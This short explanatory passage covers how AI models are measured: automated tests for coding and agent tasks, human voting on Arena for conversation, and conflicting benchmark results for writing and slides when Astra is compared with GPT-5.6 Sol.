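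Human preference is no longer the main published measure for coding and agent tasks. A test can show whether a program runs or a form is filled in correctly, while a person reading a long record of an agent's actions might miss a failure. For conversation, the best-known public measure is still Arena, where people vote.

Writing and presentation fall in between, and different measures can give conflicting results for the same model. OpenAI calls Astra its best model for well-laid-out slides and clear documents. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Astra did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the rubrics and analytical quality of its AA-Briefcase test, but worse on presentation quality. Astra also scored about 45 Elo points lower than GPT-5.6 Sol on GDPval-AA v2, which corresponds to winning about 44% of comparisons between the two.
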